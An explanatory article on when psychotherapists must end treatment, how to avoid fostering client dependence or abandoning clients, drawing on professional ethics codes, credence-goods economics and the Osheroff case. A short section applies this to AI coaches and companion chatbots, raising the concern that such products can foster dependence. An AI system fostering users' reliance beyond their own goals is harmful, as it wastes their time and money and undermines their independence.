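# Ending therapy and avoiding client dependence: professional duties and what they imply for AI coaches

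## Why does a therapist have a duty to stop?

Psychotherapy treats mental and emotional problems through conversation with a trained professional. Professional rules for psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists cover when to end treatment, how to prepare the client, and what the therapist owes to someone who still needs care. Many professional bodies also ask their members to build up the client's independence. Conversational AI systems now coach people towards personal, health and work goals over weeks or months. When to end the coaching is also a question for these systems, most of which work outside any profession or licensing system.

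Ruth, an invented client, went to a therapist because she was having panic attacks on trains and in supermarkets. The attacks stopped after some weeks of treatment, and she hasn't had one for months. She still books an hour every week because she likes it.

Termination is the ending of a professional helping relationship, whether planned or not. Some writers use the word only for endings that a therapist handles well. Barnett and Coffman (2015), in *Termination and Abandonment*, a guide for practising therapists, contrast termination in this sense with abandonment, which is ending or neglecting care improperly, in a way that puts a client who still needs help at risk. The glossary of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* defines abandonment similarly, in a revised text that the association hoped to adopt in autumn 2026. Barnett and Coffman point out that a therapist can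 also abandon a client without ending therapy, for instance by being out of reach in a crisis or by going away without arranging cover.

It is harder to say whether Ruth depends on her therapist. Client dependence is a client's reliance on the helper to cope, decide or feel well, and it may be useful or harmful. In the early weeks Ruth perhaps got onto a train only because she knew she could talk about it on Thursday, and that reliance did her good. A helper fosters dependence by acting so that a person relies on the helper more than serves that person's own goals. Ruth's therapist would be doing this by answering every mention of stopping with a hint that the attacks might return. A therapist with no bad intent could produce the same result by enjoying Ruth's company and never raising the subject of ending.

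Her bookings don't show whether she still needs therapy, since a client who merely enjoys the sessions would book them in the same way. Better evidence would be how well she manages trains and supermarkets, the agreed goal, when the therapist is not available. She has little chance to find out if she sees the therapist every week without a break.

### Why the client's wish does not settle it

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) requires psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, and Barnett and Coffman hold that a therapist doesn't need the client's permission to do so. The obvious case for letting Ruth continue is that she is an adult spending her own money, nobody tells a gym member to stay away once she is fit, and the same code includes self-determination among the rights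 that psychologists respect. Ruth may leave whenever she likes, but her wish to stay carries less weight because of what she can know, how she came to trust the therapist, and who earns from the next session.

The classic argument about knowledge comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on uncertainty and medical care. He observed that buyers of most goods understand what a product will do for them about as well as its maker does, even if they don't know how to make it. But patients know far less than their doctor about what a treatment is likely to achieve. They also can't try it beforehand, so they have to trust the person who sells it.

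Economists call services of this kind credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, illustrate the difficulty with a car repair. If the car runs again, the owner knows the fault is gone, but she cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced an engine that needed only an adjustment. They distinguish overcharging, which is billing for work the seller never did, from overtreatment, which is doing more work than the customer needed. A customer who can check what work the seller did is safe from overcharging but not from overtreatment. Ruth is in that position, because she attended every session on the bill but cannot tell whether the last twenty helped her stay well.

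There is some evidence that this kind of ignorance matters in medicine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from other patients in health as well as knowledge, and surgery is very different from a weekly conversation, so the figure is only suggestive for psychotherapy.

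Ruth would insist that therapy differs from car repair because she enjoys even a needless session, while a driver gains nothing from a needless new engine. But she came for treatment and may well believe she is still getting it. If she now wants company or a place to think aloud, she can choose that sensibly only after somebody has told her that the treatment has done its work, and the therapist is best placed to do so. The gap in knowledge therefore supports a duty to tell her, but it does not by itself show that the therapist should stop if Ruth still wants to continue after hearing this.

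That further step depends on influence. Barnett and Coffman describe the therapist as a fiduciary, a person who accepts another's trust and must act only in that other person's interest. Drawing on legal writers, they add that a fiduciary always has the power to exert undue influence. Ruth arrived frightened and got better while seeing this therapist. If the therapist now suggests carrying on for a while, just to be safe, she will probably hear a clinical opinion, even if the therapist meant it as a courtesy. Arrow noted that doctors in some past period may not have known much more than their patients, and that both sides' belief that doctors know more is what shapes their dealings. The same could hold for a therapist who is no better than Ruth at predicting whether the panic will return. The therapist has therefore partly produced her agreement to continue, and cannot simply point to it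 as a justification.

Money makes this worse because therapists in private practice usually charge by the session, so the person who advises Ruth on whether she needs another month would also be paid for it. Arrow wrote that society expects a doctor's advice about further treatment to be entirely free of self-interest, but added that the ethical pressure is surely weaker in practice than in theory. Some trades separate the roles of adviser and seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of separating doctors from pharmacies, so that whoever prescribes a drug doesn't profit from its sale. Ordinary private therapy has no such separation, and a duty to stop is one substitute for it. How much payment changes what therapists do is an empirical question, and it does not always favour continuing. A clinic with a long waiting list, or an insurer that pays for only ten sessions, creates pressure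 to finish early.

Unnecessary therapy can harm clients, according to the College of Registered Psychotherapists of Ontario (CRPO), which regulates the profession in the province. Its practice standard *Unnecessary Treatment* lists the harms as false expectations and wasted time and money, and says that one of the important goals of therapy is the client's independence from it. Ruth, for example, might falsely believe that she is well only because of her Thursday sessions. She could believe this for years, because she never misses a session and so never finds out whether she would stay well without one.

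The client still has a say in the decision. CRPO expects therapists to review the goals and likely benefit with the client from time to time, and Barnett and Coffman recommend keeping a written record of the agreed goals and progress towards them, so that therapist and client can both judge whether the goals have been met. Ruth's account of her life also gives the therapist evidence that would otherwise be missing. If she says that the panic has gone but her father is dying and she is not coping, they can agree a new goal, which gives them a reason to continue treatment. Her saying "I like coming" is also information, though it is more about whether she enjoys therapy than whether she needs it.

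### How the duty binds

An ethics code sets out in writing how members of a profession should behave. The American Psychological Association's code contains principles, which are aspirational and should not be grounds for punishment, and standards, which are enforceable, so a member who breaks one can lose membership. Licensing boards, which decide who may practise, can also adopt such a code. Arizona's board adopted the standards but not the principles in the Arizona Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct*. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 2936* requires the state's psychology board to apply the association's code as the accepted standard of care in disciplinary cases.

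The distinction matters for Ruth's therapist. The duty to end therapy that a client no longer needs is a standard, while the general warning to guard against financial and personal factors that might lead psychologists to misuse their influence appears among the principles. A board in Arizona could therefore discipline a psychologist for continuing needless treatment, but could not base a case on that warning alone.

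### Therapy, coaching and chatbots

Psychotherapy treats distress or disorder, and in many places the law restricts who may offer it. Coaching helps clients reach goals, such as changing jobs, sleeping better or running a first marathon. It is largely unregulated, so a dissatisfied client often has no licensing board to complain to. The two overlap. The American Counseling Association defines counselling as a professional relationship that helps people reach "mental health, wellness, education, and career goals", and many coaches would describe their work similarly. A coach may therefore help with the same career problem as a counsellor without holding a licence that could be revoked.

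An AI coach is a conversational AI system that helps a person towards a personal, health or work goal over repeated sessions. Ruth would be using one if she planned longer and longer train journeys with an app and reviewed each one with it afterwards. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers mainly for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Ruth would be using one if she told a friendly character in an app about her day every evening. One system could serve both purposes, and a user can move from the first to the second without noticing, much as Ruth's therapy hour has gradually changed from treatment into company.

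More of the therapist's duty could carry over to AI coaches than to AI companions. A coach works towards a goal, so we can ask whether the person has reached it and whether further sessions still help. A companion, like a friendship, has no such end point, so it is hard to say when a user "no longer needs the service". Both products can still be criticised for fostering dependence, because even companion users have their own goals, such as sleeping enough or keeping up with friends, which the product can help or hinder.

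Psychologists' codes apply to software only through the psychologists who build or use it. In a draft revision of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), the American Psychological Association asks psychologists who help create new technologies, including conversational AI, to make reasonable efforts to keep those technologies in line with the code's core principles. The request is among the draft's aspirational principles, so it would not be enforceable as it stands even if the association adopted it, and it would not cover an engineer with no psychology licence. The revision was still under discussion in August 2026, when members of the task force were due to present the current draft at the association's convention, according to the programme entry American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

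### Holding on too long and letting go too soon

A helper who holds on too long takes up Ruth's money and time, and perhaps keeps her from discovering that she can manage alone. One who lets go too soon could leave her on a platform in the middle of an attack with nobody to ring. In the credence-goods literature, these errors are overtreatment and undertreatment. A client whose therapist lets go too soon usually knows that something has gone wrong. In the reader comments under Barnett and Coffman's article, one person describes a therapist who ended two and a half years of work by email, and another lost a psychologist after more than a decade, with no referral. Such accounts are one-sided, and an article about abandonment will attract them. But a client whose therapist holds on too long may be as contented as Ruth and not know there is anything to complain of.

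Barnett and Coffman write that some therapists misunderstand their obligations because they fear being accused of abandonment if they end treatment against the client's wishes. In private practice, the weekly fee gives them another reason to continue. Punishing only abandonment would add to this pressure, but punishing only needless treatment would lead some therapists to stop while clients still need help. Part of the answer is pretermination counselling, in which the therapist talks with the client beforehand about why therapy is ending, what she has achieved and where else she can find help. This gives the client a chance to object while the plan can still change. Barnett and Coffman also advise therapists to make clear that former clients may get in touch again if difficulties return. A client whose therapy ended a few weeks too early can then call her therapist and resume.

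## When do ethics codes require a therapist to end treatment?

Suppose Ruth's therapist is a psychologist who works under the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA). Standard 10.10 requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is not likely to benefit from it, or is being harmed by it. Any one of these conditions is enough. Ruth could go on benefiting for years without being harmed, since an hour of sympathetic attention probably does her some good, but her therapist must still end therapy if she no longer needs it.

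### Need, benefit and harm

The code does not define need. The obvious reading ties it to the problem that brought the client in, so Ruth stopped needing therapy some time after her panic attacks ended. But if she and her therapist had agreed to work on "feeling more at peace", it would be hard to say when she no longer needed help. A vague goal like this makes this part of the duty almost impossible to apply. Standard 10.01 helps a little, because it requires psychologists to tell clients early on about the nature and anticipated course of therapy. If the therapist told Ruth to expect about fifteen sessions, the therapist has a reason to discuss ending therapy once they pass that number.

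Likely benefit is a separate question from need, because a client can need help badly and still have nothing to gain from the help on offer. Tom, another invented client, has been depressed for a year and is as low after thirty sessions as he was at the start. His therapist has to judge whether more sessions are likely to help. Had he improved in the first ten sessions and then stayed the same for twenty, the early improvement would justify another session only if it made further improvement likely. A slow start doesn't oblige the therapist to stop either, if there is good reason to expect progress. If therapy ends because it isn't helping, Tom will still be depressed, so he needs a referral far more than Ruth does.

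The harm condition applies only when continued treatment is currently harming the client. If Tom gets worse because he has lost his job, therapy is not harming him and may be helping him cope. The condition would be met if he were getting worse because each session left him brooding for three days. The therapist sees the same decline in both cases and can't observe how Tom would have done without treatment.

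### "Reasonably clear"

A therapist can rarely be certain about any of this, and the code doesn't require certainty. It defines "reasonable" as the prevailing professional judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances, given what the psychologist knew or should have known at the time. This protects a therapist whose sensible forecast turns out wrong, but gives less protection to one who didn't ask about the client's progress. If Ruth's therapist hasn't asked about trains since the spring, "I didn't know she was better" is a poor defence, because a competent colleague would have found out.

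The definition's weakness is that it depends on what other psychologists would conclude. If most therapists in a city see clients like Ruth for three years, a therapist who does the same can appeal to the prevailing judgment, even if that judgment is wrong. The APA explains that words like "reasonably" leave room for professional judgment and guard against rigid rules that would soon be outdated. That is a fair reason, but under this wording the duty to end treatment can be no stricter than common practice in the profession.

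### What a psychologist must do and may do

Standard 10.10 also permits a psychologist to end therapy when the client, or someone with whom the client has a relationship, threatens or otherwise endangers the psychologist. The psychologist may do so even if the client still needs treatment and is doing well in it, but is not required to. Before ending therapy for any reason, the psychologist must provide pretermination counselling and suggest other providers as appropriate, unless the actions of the client or whoever pays for the treatment make this impossible.

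Therapy often ends because the therapist retires, moves away, falls ill or finds that they cannot work with a particular client. Standard 10.10 doesn't require, allow or forbid ending therapy for these reasons, and the code's introduction states that conduct isn't ethical or unethical just because the code doesn't address it. The code does expressly forbid psychologists from ending therapy to get around the ban on sexual relationships with a client's close relatives, guardians or partners.

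### The 2024 draft

In its December 2024 draft revision, the American Psychological Association moves these rules to Standard 9.10 and extends them from therapy to psychological services generally, including assessment and work with organisations. The draft keeps the conditions on need and likely benefit but changes the one on harm. Psychologists would have to stop when it is reasonably clear that people "may be harmed" if the service continues.

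Taken literally, this is a very low bar, because most treatments that can help can also do harm, and a psychologist could usually agree that a client *may* come to harm. A strict reader could conclude that hardly any therapy should continue. Presumably the drafters wanted psychologists to act on warning signs before the damage is done, which is sensible, but a phrase such as "is likely to be harmed" would have achieved this with less risk of such a strict reading.

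However, the draft defines harm narrowly, as "the intentional or unintentional act of maltreatment", and excludes negative outcomes that someone perceives as resulting from a psychologist's professional decisions. Tom's brooding after each session would probably not count as harm if his therapist were conducting an accepted treatment properly. Ruth's growing conviction that she can't cope without her Thursday sessions perhaps wouldn't either. In such cases, the therapist would have to stop only if the client no longer needed treatment or was unlikely to benefit from it. It is unclear whether the definition applies to Standard 9.10, which contains the duty to stop, because that standard is enforceable and the definition appears among the draft's unenforceable principles.

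A new clause would allow psychologists to end services "before it is indicated", so long as they first provide consultation or referrals. The clause has some merit, because a therapist who has come to dread a client is unlikely to help him much, and the present code doesn't make clear whether that therapist may stop. But the new clause doesn't require a reason for stopping. Tom's therapist could stop in the middle of a treatment that was working, and giving him a list of three names would arguably meet the condition, because the draft requires consultation or referrals, not both.

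The draft has a less obvious gap. The current code requires psychologists to prepare clients for every kind of ending. The draft's Standard 9.10 drops the term "pretermination counseling" and requires consultation or referral only when therapy ends early. Read literally, it would allow a psychologist who rightly concluded that Ruth no longer needed therapy to tell her so at the end of a session and not book another. Other parts of the draft, such as the general obligation to minimise harm, might forbid this. Still, it would be odd for the standard on endings to give a client more protection when her therapist is leaving early than when her therapist is obeying the duty to stop.

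The draft could still change. The public had 90 days to comment on it, until 19 March 2025 according to the International Association of Applied Psychology (IAAP). The APA Ethics Code Task Force (2025) reported more than 2,650 comments, and 66 groups were among the respondents. It expected to finish reviewing the comments in late 2025 or early 2026 and then publish a new draft for comment. The American Psychological Association programme for August 2026 still mentioned only the first comment period, which suggests that no second consultation had taken place by then. No final code appears to have followed, so Standard 10.10 still applies.

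### Counsellors, social workers and Ontario's psychotherapists

Counsellors have almost the same duty. Clause A.10.c of the American Counseling Association's (ACA) 2026 draft code requires them to end counselling when any of the psychologists' three grounds is "reasonably apparent". They may also end it when the client, or someone the client has a relationship with, puts the counsellor in jeopardy, or when the client doesn't pay the agreed fees. The psychologists' Standard 10.10 has no clause on nonpayment. Counsellors must also provide pretermination counselling and recommend other providers when necessary.

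The termination clause (A.11.c) in the American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* already has the same three grounds on which a counsellor must end treatment, and the same permissions. The counsellors' draft therefore keeps the phrase "is being harmed", which the psychologists' draft would replace.

Clause A.10.a of the draft also requires counsellors to end treatment when they lack the competence to help a client. They should not begin or continue, and should suggest suitable referrals. If the client declines the referrals, the counsellor must still stop. For example, if Tom develops an eating disorder that his counsellor has no training to treat, the counsellor must end treatment even if Tom would rather stay with someone he trusts. That seems right for a dangerous illness, though it may leave Tom with no help at all.

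Elsewhere the same draft tells counsellors to respect a client's freedom to choose whether to "enter into or remain in" counselling. This sentence comes from the clause on informed consent, so it is most naturally read as protecting people from being pushed into counselling or kept there, not as giving Ruth a right to continue when her counsellor proposes to stop. If it gave every client that right, clause A.10.c would bind counsellors only when the client agreed, and would have little point. Ruth can still fairly claim a part in the decision, because the draft has counsellor and client review the counselling plan together to see whether it is still working.

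It is unclear whether the ACA has adopted the draft. In January 2026, NBCC (2026), the National Board for Certified Counselors, reported that the ACA aimed to put the final text before its Governing Board in autumn 2026. PCA's *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026), a counselling association's appeal to its members, reported that only 80 people had engaged with the draft by the time of the ACA's conference. The press page of the American Counseling Association (2026) carried no announcement of a new code in autumn 2026. This is weak evidence that the draft has not been adopted, since a press page can leave things out, but the 2014 code is safer to cite until the ACA announces a new one.

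The National Association of Social Workers words the duty differently in its code, as revised in 2021. Under Standard 1.17 (1.16 in older versions), social workers should end services that are no longer required or "no longer serve the clients' needs or interests". The standard doesn't list harm as a separate ground, presumably because a harmful service can't be in the client's interests. "Interests" is broader than "needs", so Ruth might argue that a weekly conversation serves her interests very well. Her social worker could answer that paying for treatment she doesn't require serves them badly, and that the services are "no longer required", which is enough by itself to end them.

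The American clauses on termination do not include a periodic review like the one in Ontario's standard on unnecessary treatment. A rule that applies once something "becomes reasonably clear" has little effect if the therapist never checks. A regular review raises the question of stopping even when therapist and client are both comfortable.

### How the duty grew

The APA published its first ethics code in 1953 and revised it in 1959 and 1963. By 1963 the code included a modest duty to end treatment. Its principle on client welfare said that a psychologist "attempts to terminate" a clinical or consulting relationship when it is reasonably clear to the psychologist that the client is not benefiting. Failure to benefit was the only ground, and the psychologist was the one to judge it.

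The 1981 version required psychologists to end such a relationship, not just attempt to, and to offer help in finding an alternative. It also dropped the words "to the psychologist". The 1992 code added the two other grounds, that the client no longer needs the service or is being harmed by it. The rule that bears most directly on Ruth, who is well and likes coming, is therefore much newer than the one that bears on Tom. Under the 1963 text, her therapist could have justified continuing by pointing out that she was still getting something from the sessions.

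The 2002 code also changed the 1992 criterion that a client "is not benefiting" to "is not likely to benefit". Read strictly, the older phrase would have required a therapist to end treatment whenever a client stopped improving for a while. The newer one lets the therapist continue if the client is likely to improve later. It also gives an optimistic therapist more room to continue, because a lack of progress so far is no longer enough to require ending treatment.

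### What the codes leave open

None of these codes specifies the period over which a therapist should judge benefit. A client may be no better than last week, slightly better than a few months ago and worse than a year ago. The therapist can therefore choose the comparison that supports what they already want to do, whether that is to continue or to free a place for someone on a long waiting list. Agreeing on the period in advance would remove much of this freedom. The codes leave that to therapists, probably because a sensible period for a phobia would be far too short for a personality disorder.

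It is harder to decide whether therapy should end when it may be keeping a client stable. Marek, another invented client, has been in hospital four times with severe depression. He now sees a therapist once a month and has been well for three years. His condition hasn't improved in that time, so if benefit means improvement, his therapist should have stopped long ago. But if he would probably be back in hospital without the sessions, he is benefiting a great deal. The codes don't settle which reading is correct. Surely it is better to compare how Marek is doing with how he would do without therapy, as we would for someone whose tablets keep her blood pressure down.

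But Ruth's therapist can use the same argument. Ruth has also been well for months while attending regularly, and perhaps the sessions are the reason. The argument is much weaker in her case because she has no history of relapse, whereas Marek's four relapses are some evidence that he needs continuing support. Ruth's therapist would learn more from seeing her less often for a while than from another discussion of whether she feels ready.

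The codes also differ on who judges when treatment should end. The 1963 text left it to the psychologist, and the present one refers to the judgment of the profession. The counsellors' draft involves the client through joint reviews but doesn't specify what happens if client and counsellor disagree. Clients know best how they feel and what they can manage between sessions, but they are less able to tell whether a different treatment would have worked faster, which is what Tom most needs to find out.

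### Osheroff v. Chestnut Lodge

The best-known dispute over a treatment that continued without helping involved Rafael Osheroff, a kidney specialist of about 42. In January 1979 he entered Chestnut Lodge with severe depression. The lodge was a private psychiatric hospital in Maryland known for intensive psychoanalytic therapy. Its staff diagnosed both depression and a narcissistic personality disorder, and treated him with individual psychotherapy four times a week and no antidepressants. Over about seven months he lost some 40 pounds, slept very badly and paced so much that his feet swelled and blistered.

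His family consulted an outside psychiatrist, who intervened on his behalf. The staff reviewed his treatment at a case conference and decided not to change it. He grew worse, and the family moved him to Silver Hill, a hospital in Connecticut, where doctors gave him antipsychotic and antidepressant drugs. He began to improve within three weeks, left within three months and went back to practising medicine.

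Osheroff sued Chestnut Lodge in 1982. Maryland law required such claims to go to an arbitration panel first, and the panel found in his favour and awarded damages. Either side could still take the case to court, but they settled in 1987 before any trial, so the case set no legal precedent on whether a hospital must abandon a treatment that isn't working. His recovery after the change of treatment also doesn't prove that the drugs caused it, since depressive episodes often lift in time, although improvement within weeks after seven months of decline suggests that they did.

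The case became famous through an argument in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 1990. In *The Psychiatric Patient's Right to Effective Treatment*, Gerald Klerman, a psychiatrist who had helped develop a form of psychotherapy for depression, argued that psychiatrists should use treatments backed by substantial evidence, and that the best evidence comes from controlled trials. Such trials supported drugs and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. Klerman knew of none that supported intensive psychoanalytic therapy for severe depression or narcissistic personality disorder. In his view, the hospital could not defend its choice by pointing out that a respected school of psychiatrists worked the same way.

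Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, replied in *Law, Science, and Psychiatric Malpractice*. He objected that Klerman was drawing a general standard of care from a case that no court had decided, and was using the threat of malpractice suits to settle a scientific dispute. The law has traditionally allowed a doctor to follow a method that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Much of psychotherapy had no controlled trials behind it in 1990, so protecting only treatments with trial evidence would have exposed many therapists to lawsuits.

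Stone was right about the law, and his worry about untested methods is a good reason not to treat every gap in the evidence as negligence. But it is a weaker excuse for what happened on the ward. Even without a controlled trial, the staff could see the patient losing weight and walking his feet raw month after month, and they knew that another treatment existed. Therapists can judge whether a patient is "not likely to benefit" partly from how that patient is doing, and after several months this patient was doing badly.

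The psychologists' code did not govern the hospital's psychiatrists, but the case shows how the code's definition of "reasonable" might work. If the "psychologists engaged in similar activities" are others who practise the same kind of therapy, they can keep approving treatment that outsiders would stop. Regular review might not have helped Osheroff, because Chestnut Lodge did review his treatment, and its reviewers believed in it. The challenge came from an outside psychiatrist whom his family had to find themselves.

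## What counts as abandoning a client, and what does a proper ending involve?

Tom has had thirty sessions and is as depressed as when he started. If his therapist decides that more sessions are unlikely to help, the codes require the therapist to end treatment. An email that evening cancelling all further appointments would end it, but it would leave him with no treatment and no idea where to find any, which is abandonment on almost any definition. The same email would hurt Ruth, but she is well, so it probably wouldn't put her in danger.

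The glossary of the American Counseling Association's 2026 draft code defines abandonment as an "inappropriate ending or arbitrary termination" of counselling that leaves the client at risk. A careful ending therefore isn't abandonment just because the client later relapses. The definition covers only endings, so it doesn't apply to a counsellor who keeps a client but ignores his calls for a month. Clause A.11 of the draft covers that case by forbidding neglect as well as abandonment. It also requires counsellors to help arrange further treatment, when necessary, during holidays and illness and after termination.

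### What a client would have to prove

Abandonment can also be malpractice, for which a client can sue for damages. The client must first show that a professional relationship existed. Each US state has its own legal definition of that relationship, according to MDedge's *How to avoid abandonment claims when terminating care*. PRMS, which advises psychiatrists on legal risk, warns in *Psychiatric Abandonment?* that a dispute will depend mainly on what the clinician did and how the supposed patient understood it, so a written disclaimer may not help the clinician.

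The other elements concern the ending and its results. Psychiatric Times' *Psychiatric Abandonment* lists a continuing need for treatment, the lack of a suitable substitute, and damage caused by the ending. Psychiatric News' *Ensuring a Smooth Termination Process Reduces Risk of Abandonment Claims* puts more weight on whether the clinician ended treatment unilaterally, without notice or a chance for the patient to find other care. In *Termination*, Felton and Polowy (2015), writing as lawyers for the National Association of Social Workers, add that dissatisfaction with the outcome is not enough to establish abandonment. They also expect the client to show that the ending wasn't his own fault, for example by showing that he kept his appointments, followed recommendations and paid his bills.

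Many clients with justified complaints would fail to meet these requirements. If Tom received the email, found a better therapist within two weeks and recovered, he would have little to sue for. He could still complain to a licensing board or a professional ethics committee, whose job is to enforce rules rather than compensate clients.

Barnett and Coffman cite three rulings, *Capps v. Valk* (1962), *Collins v. Meeker* (1967) and *Sparks v. Hicks* (1996), for the principle that clinicians may stop treatment when, in their professional judgment, continuing isn't in the client's interests, even if the client disagrees. The clinician must give the client, in the words of *Capps*, "notice and opportunity to procure the services of another". Barnett and Coffman quote the ruling with "health professional" in square brackets, presumably in place of a word for a doctor. The principle fits psychotherapy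 less well than much of medicine. A second surgeon can usually take over the care of a healing wound using the notes, but Tom would have to tell a stranger about the worst year of his life again.

Given what a client has to prove, fear of an abandonment accusation seems excessive when the clinician gives notice, reasons and referrals. ABPP's *Time to Say Goodbye* reports that fear even among psychologists whose clients are making no progress, citing a 2008 article by Younggren and Gottlieb on the history and risks of ending treatment. Continuing also carries legal risk. PRMS advises psychiatrists not to reverse a decision to stop just because the patient asks, since ineffective treatment could count as substandard care. Another article in Psychiatric Times describes malpractice claims and ethics complaints where the obvious question was why the clinician hadn't ended treatment sooner. This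 advice comes from people who see the treatments that went wrong, so it is a better guide to how claims arise than to how common they are.

### A proper ending, step by step

Preparation for the ending starts at the first session, when Barnett and Coffman want therapists to explain how treatment might end and who will cover for them when they are away. *Termination of psychotherapy* (Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran, 2025), a systematic review of 67 studies, mentions one that found no link between raising the subject at the first session and how patients saw their therapist. This is only one study, but it doesn't support any worry therapists may have that talk of endings will put a new client off.

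When Tom's therapist begins to think treatment should stop, the next step is to assess what Tom still needs. The Trust's *Risk Management*, guidance from an insurer of psychologists, recommends consulting a colleague before telling the client, so that the therapist has a plan ready. The colleague may also notice that the therapist is simply tired of Tom, or that a different approach is worth trying first.

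The therapist then tells Tom that treatment will end, why, and when. The codes do not set a length of notice. In one study reviewed by Rabinowitz and colleagues, planned endings took up about 8% of the therapy, and in another, therapists estimated about 17%. That would be about two to five sessions out of thirty. But these figures describe what therapists did, and nobody has shown that clients do better with five sessions of preparation than with two.

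Those sessions are for pretermination counselling. Tom needs to hear that thirty sessions of one treatment have not worked, and that this does not mean he is untreatable. He also needs time to be angry about it. The Trust suggests giving the client a summary of his original problems, any diagnosis, the treatment plan, his progress and the risks of ignoring the therapist's recommendations. If Tom has had suicidal thoughts, the therapist should state plainly in the summary that they could get worse without further treatment.

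Because Tom still needs help, he should also leave with referrals. Felton and Polowy give three as the usual minimum, with addresses and phone numbers. Someone who struggles to get out of bed can find a list hard to act on, so a joint call or meeting with the new therapist may help more. The Trust mentions both. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that patients can become more anxious when the old and new therapists never meet. Ruth needs no referral if she no longer needs treatment.

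Felton and Polowy recommend holding the last session face to face and following it with a personal letter that gives the reason for ending, the date it takes effect and a summary of treatment. They also tell social workers to leave confidential therapeutic information out of the letter, which limits what the summary can include. A short letter, with the fuller account in the therapist's records, would be the sensible compromise. According to PRMS, psychiatrists should also include details such as safety information about medication, how long they will remain available and how the patient can get the medical record.

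Finally, the therapist explains whether and how the client may come back. In one study in the 2025 review, 78% of therapists left open the possibility of returning, and another found that two-thirds of patients contacted their therapist again within three years. For Ruth, having that option has little downside and may make it easier to stop. Returning to the same treatment would make sense for Tom only if something had changed.

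### When the ending is harder

Barnett and Coffman's example of abandonment is a therapist who stops abruptly because the client can no longer pay. The American Counseling Association draft and the social workers' code both permit ending therapy over unpaid fees. Social workers may do so only if they have made the financial terms clear and discussed the consequences of not paying, and if the client is not an imminent danger to himself or others. A therapist can often avoid the problem by acting before the debt builds up. The American Counseling Association draft also lets counsellors lower a fee that would cause undue hardship, where the law allows, or help the client find comparable care he can afford.

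When an insurer, rather than the client, stops paying, courts expect psychiatrists to appeal vigorously, consult colleagues and record what they tried, even though they don't control the decision, according to Psychiatric Times. This seems reasonable, because a depressed patient is poorly placed to fight an insurance company alone.

A therapist doesn't owe a threatening client every step of the usual ending process. The Trust wouldn't expect a psychologist to meet such a client in person, and suggests considering a phone call, an email or a letter instead. Psychiatric Times warns, however, that threats rarely remove all of the clinician's duties. The two positions are compatible if a threat changes how the therapist gives notice and referrals, but the therapist must still give them. For example, a therapist who has been stalked can still mail the client a list of other clinics.

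Lack of competence is a good reason to end therapy, but therapists can easily use it as an excuse. The practice standard on discontinuing services from CRPO, Ontario's regulator, prohibits therapists from citing lack of competence when they have a different reason for stopping. It also prohibits them from ending therapy because they dislike a client or his politics, and requires them to accommodate disabilities unless this would cause undue hardship. A false reason can also harm the client. If Tom's therapist finds him tedious but tells him that his problems need a specialist, he may spend months on a waiting list for one he doesn't need.

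Even when a client refuses every referral, the counsellors' draft requires a counsellor to stop if they lack the competence to help. The counsellor can then do little more than keep a clear record of the advice they gave. PRMS warns that a psychiatrist who renews a former patient's prescription after the end date re-establishes the relationship and may have to begin the ending again.

Nearly all the guidance advises against ending therapy during a crisis. After a suicide attempt, for example, the Trust expects the psychologist to see the client through the crisis before resuming the plan to end. Felton and Polowy also prefer to postpone the ending. PRMS calls ending during a crisis risky but possible, which leaves room for a case in which an inpatient team has taken over and the therapist's role is finished.

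Ending therapy properly is much harder when nobody else is available. In a small town, all three referrals may have full waiting lists. PRMS asks psychiatrists to give patients details of local community mental health services and a physician referral service, and to remind them that hospital emergency departments are there in an emergency. It doesn't require psychiatrists to find a colleague who has agreed to take the patient. Giving these details may protect the psychiatrist, but it's a poor substitute for weekly treatment. CRPO asks for more thought, since it judges whether stopping is appropriate by the therapist's reasons, the client's condition, the availability of other services and the time the client has had to arrange them. By that test, Tom's therapist should ring the three clinics before setting an end date.

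Therapists also fall ill and die, usually without notice. The counsellors' draft would have counsellors tell clients at the outset what will happen to their care if this happens. Its glossary describes a professional will, a legal document that sets out how others should manage a counsellor's clients and records after death or incapacity. Rabinowitz and colleagues found no empirical research on endings caused by a therapist's sudden death, so these precautions rest on common sense. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) discusses a similar situation, in which a company withdraws an AI mental health tool from its users.

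### What therapists report, and how many clients leave first

Experienced therapists largely agree about how to end a successful treatment. Norcross and colleagues (2017) surveyed 65 psychotherapy experts from six theoretical schools about 80 termination tasks. In a summary for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, members of the team sorted the endorsed tasks under eight headings, including preparing openly for the end, talking through both people's feelings, planning for relapse, practising new skills outside therapy and crediting the client with the gains. The experts were much less keen on telling clients that complete success is rare, or on comparing therapy to a journey.

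The suggestion to schedule breaks before the end, so that the client can see what life is like without therapy, is particularly useful for Ruth. But the survey collected experts' views on successful treatments. It did not test whether clients do better when therapists follow these suggestions, and it is less useful for Tom, whose treatment failed.

Many clients never reach a planned ending. The same summary cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Swift and Greenberg, which pooled hundreds of studies covering tens of thousands of patients and indicated that about 20% leave early and without success. A 1993 meta-analysis had put the figure at 47%, according to another page of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. The rate depends heavily on what researchers count as leaving early, so we can't safely conclude that therapists more than halved the problem between the two studies. One study in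 the 2025 review classed 66% of endings as premature.

Researchers usually say "premature termination" when a client drops out, but Felton and Polowy use it as another name for abandonment by the therapist. A therapist still has some duties after a client drops out. Barnett and Coffman advise making a reasonable effort to reach a client who still needs treatment, and stating in writing what treatment is advisable and why. Felton and Polowy suggest telling clients at the start that the therapist will close a case after a set number of days without contact, and that the client may return later.

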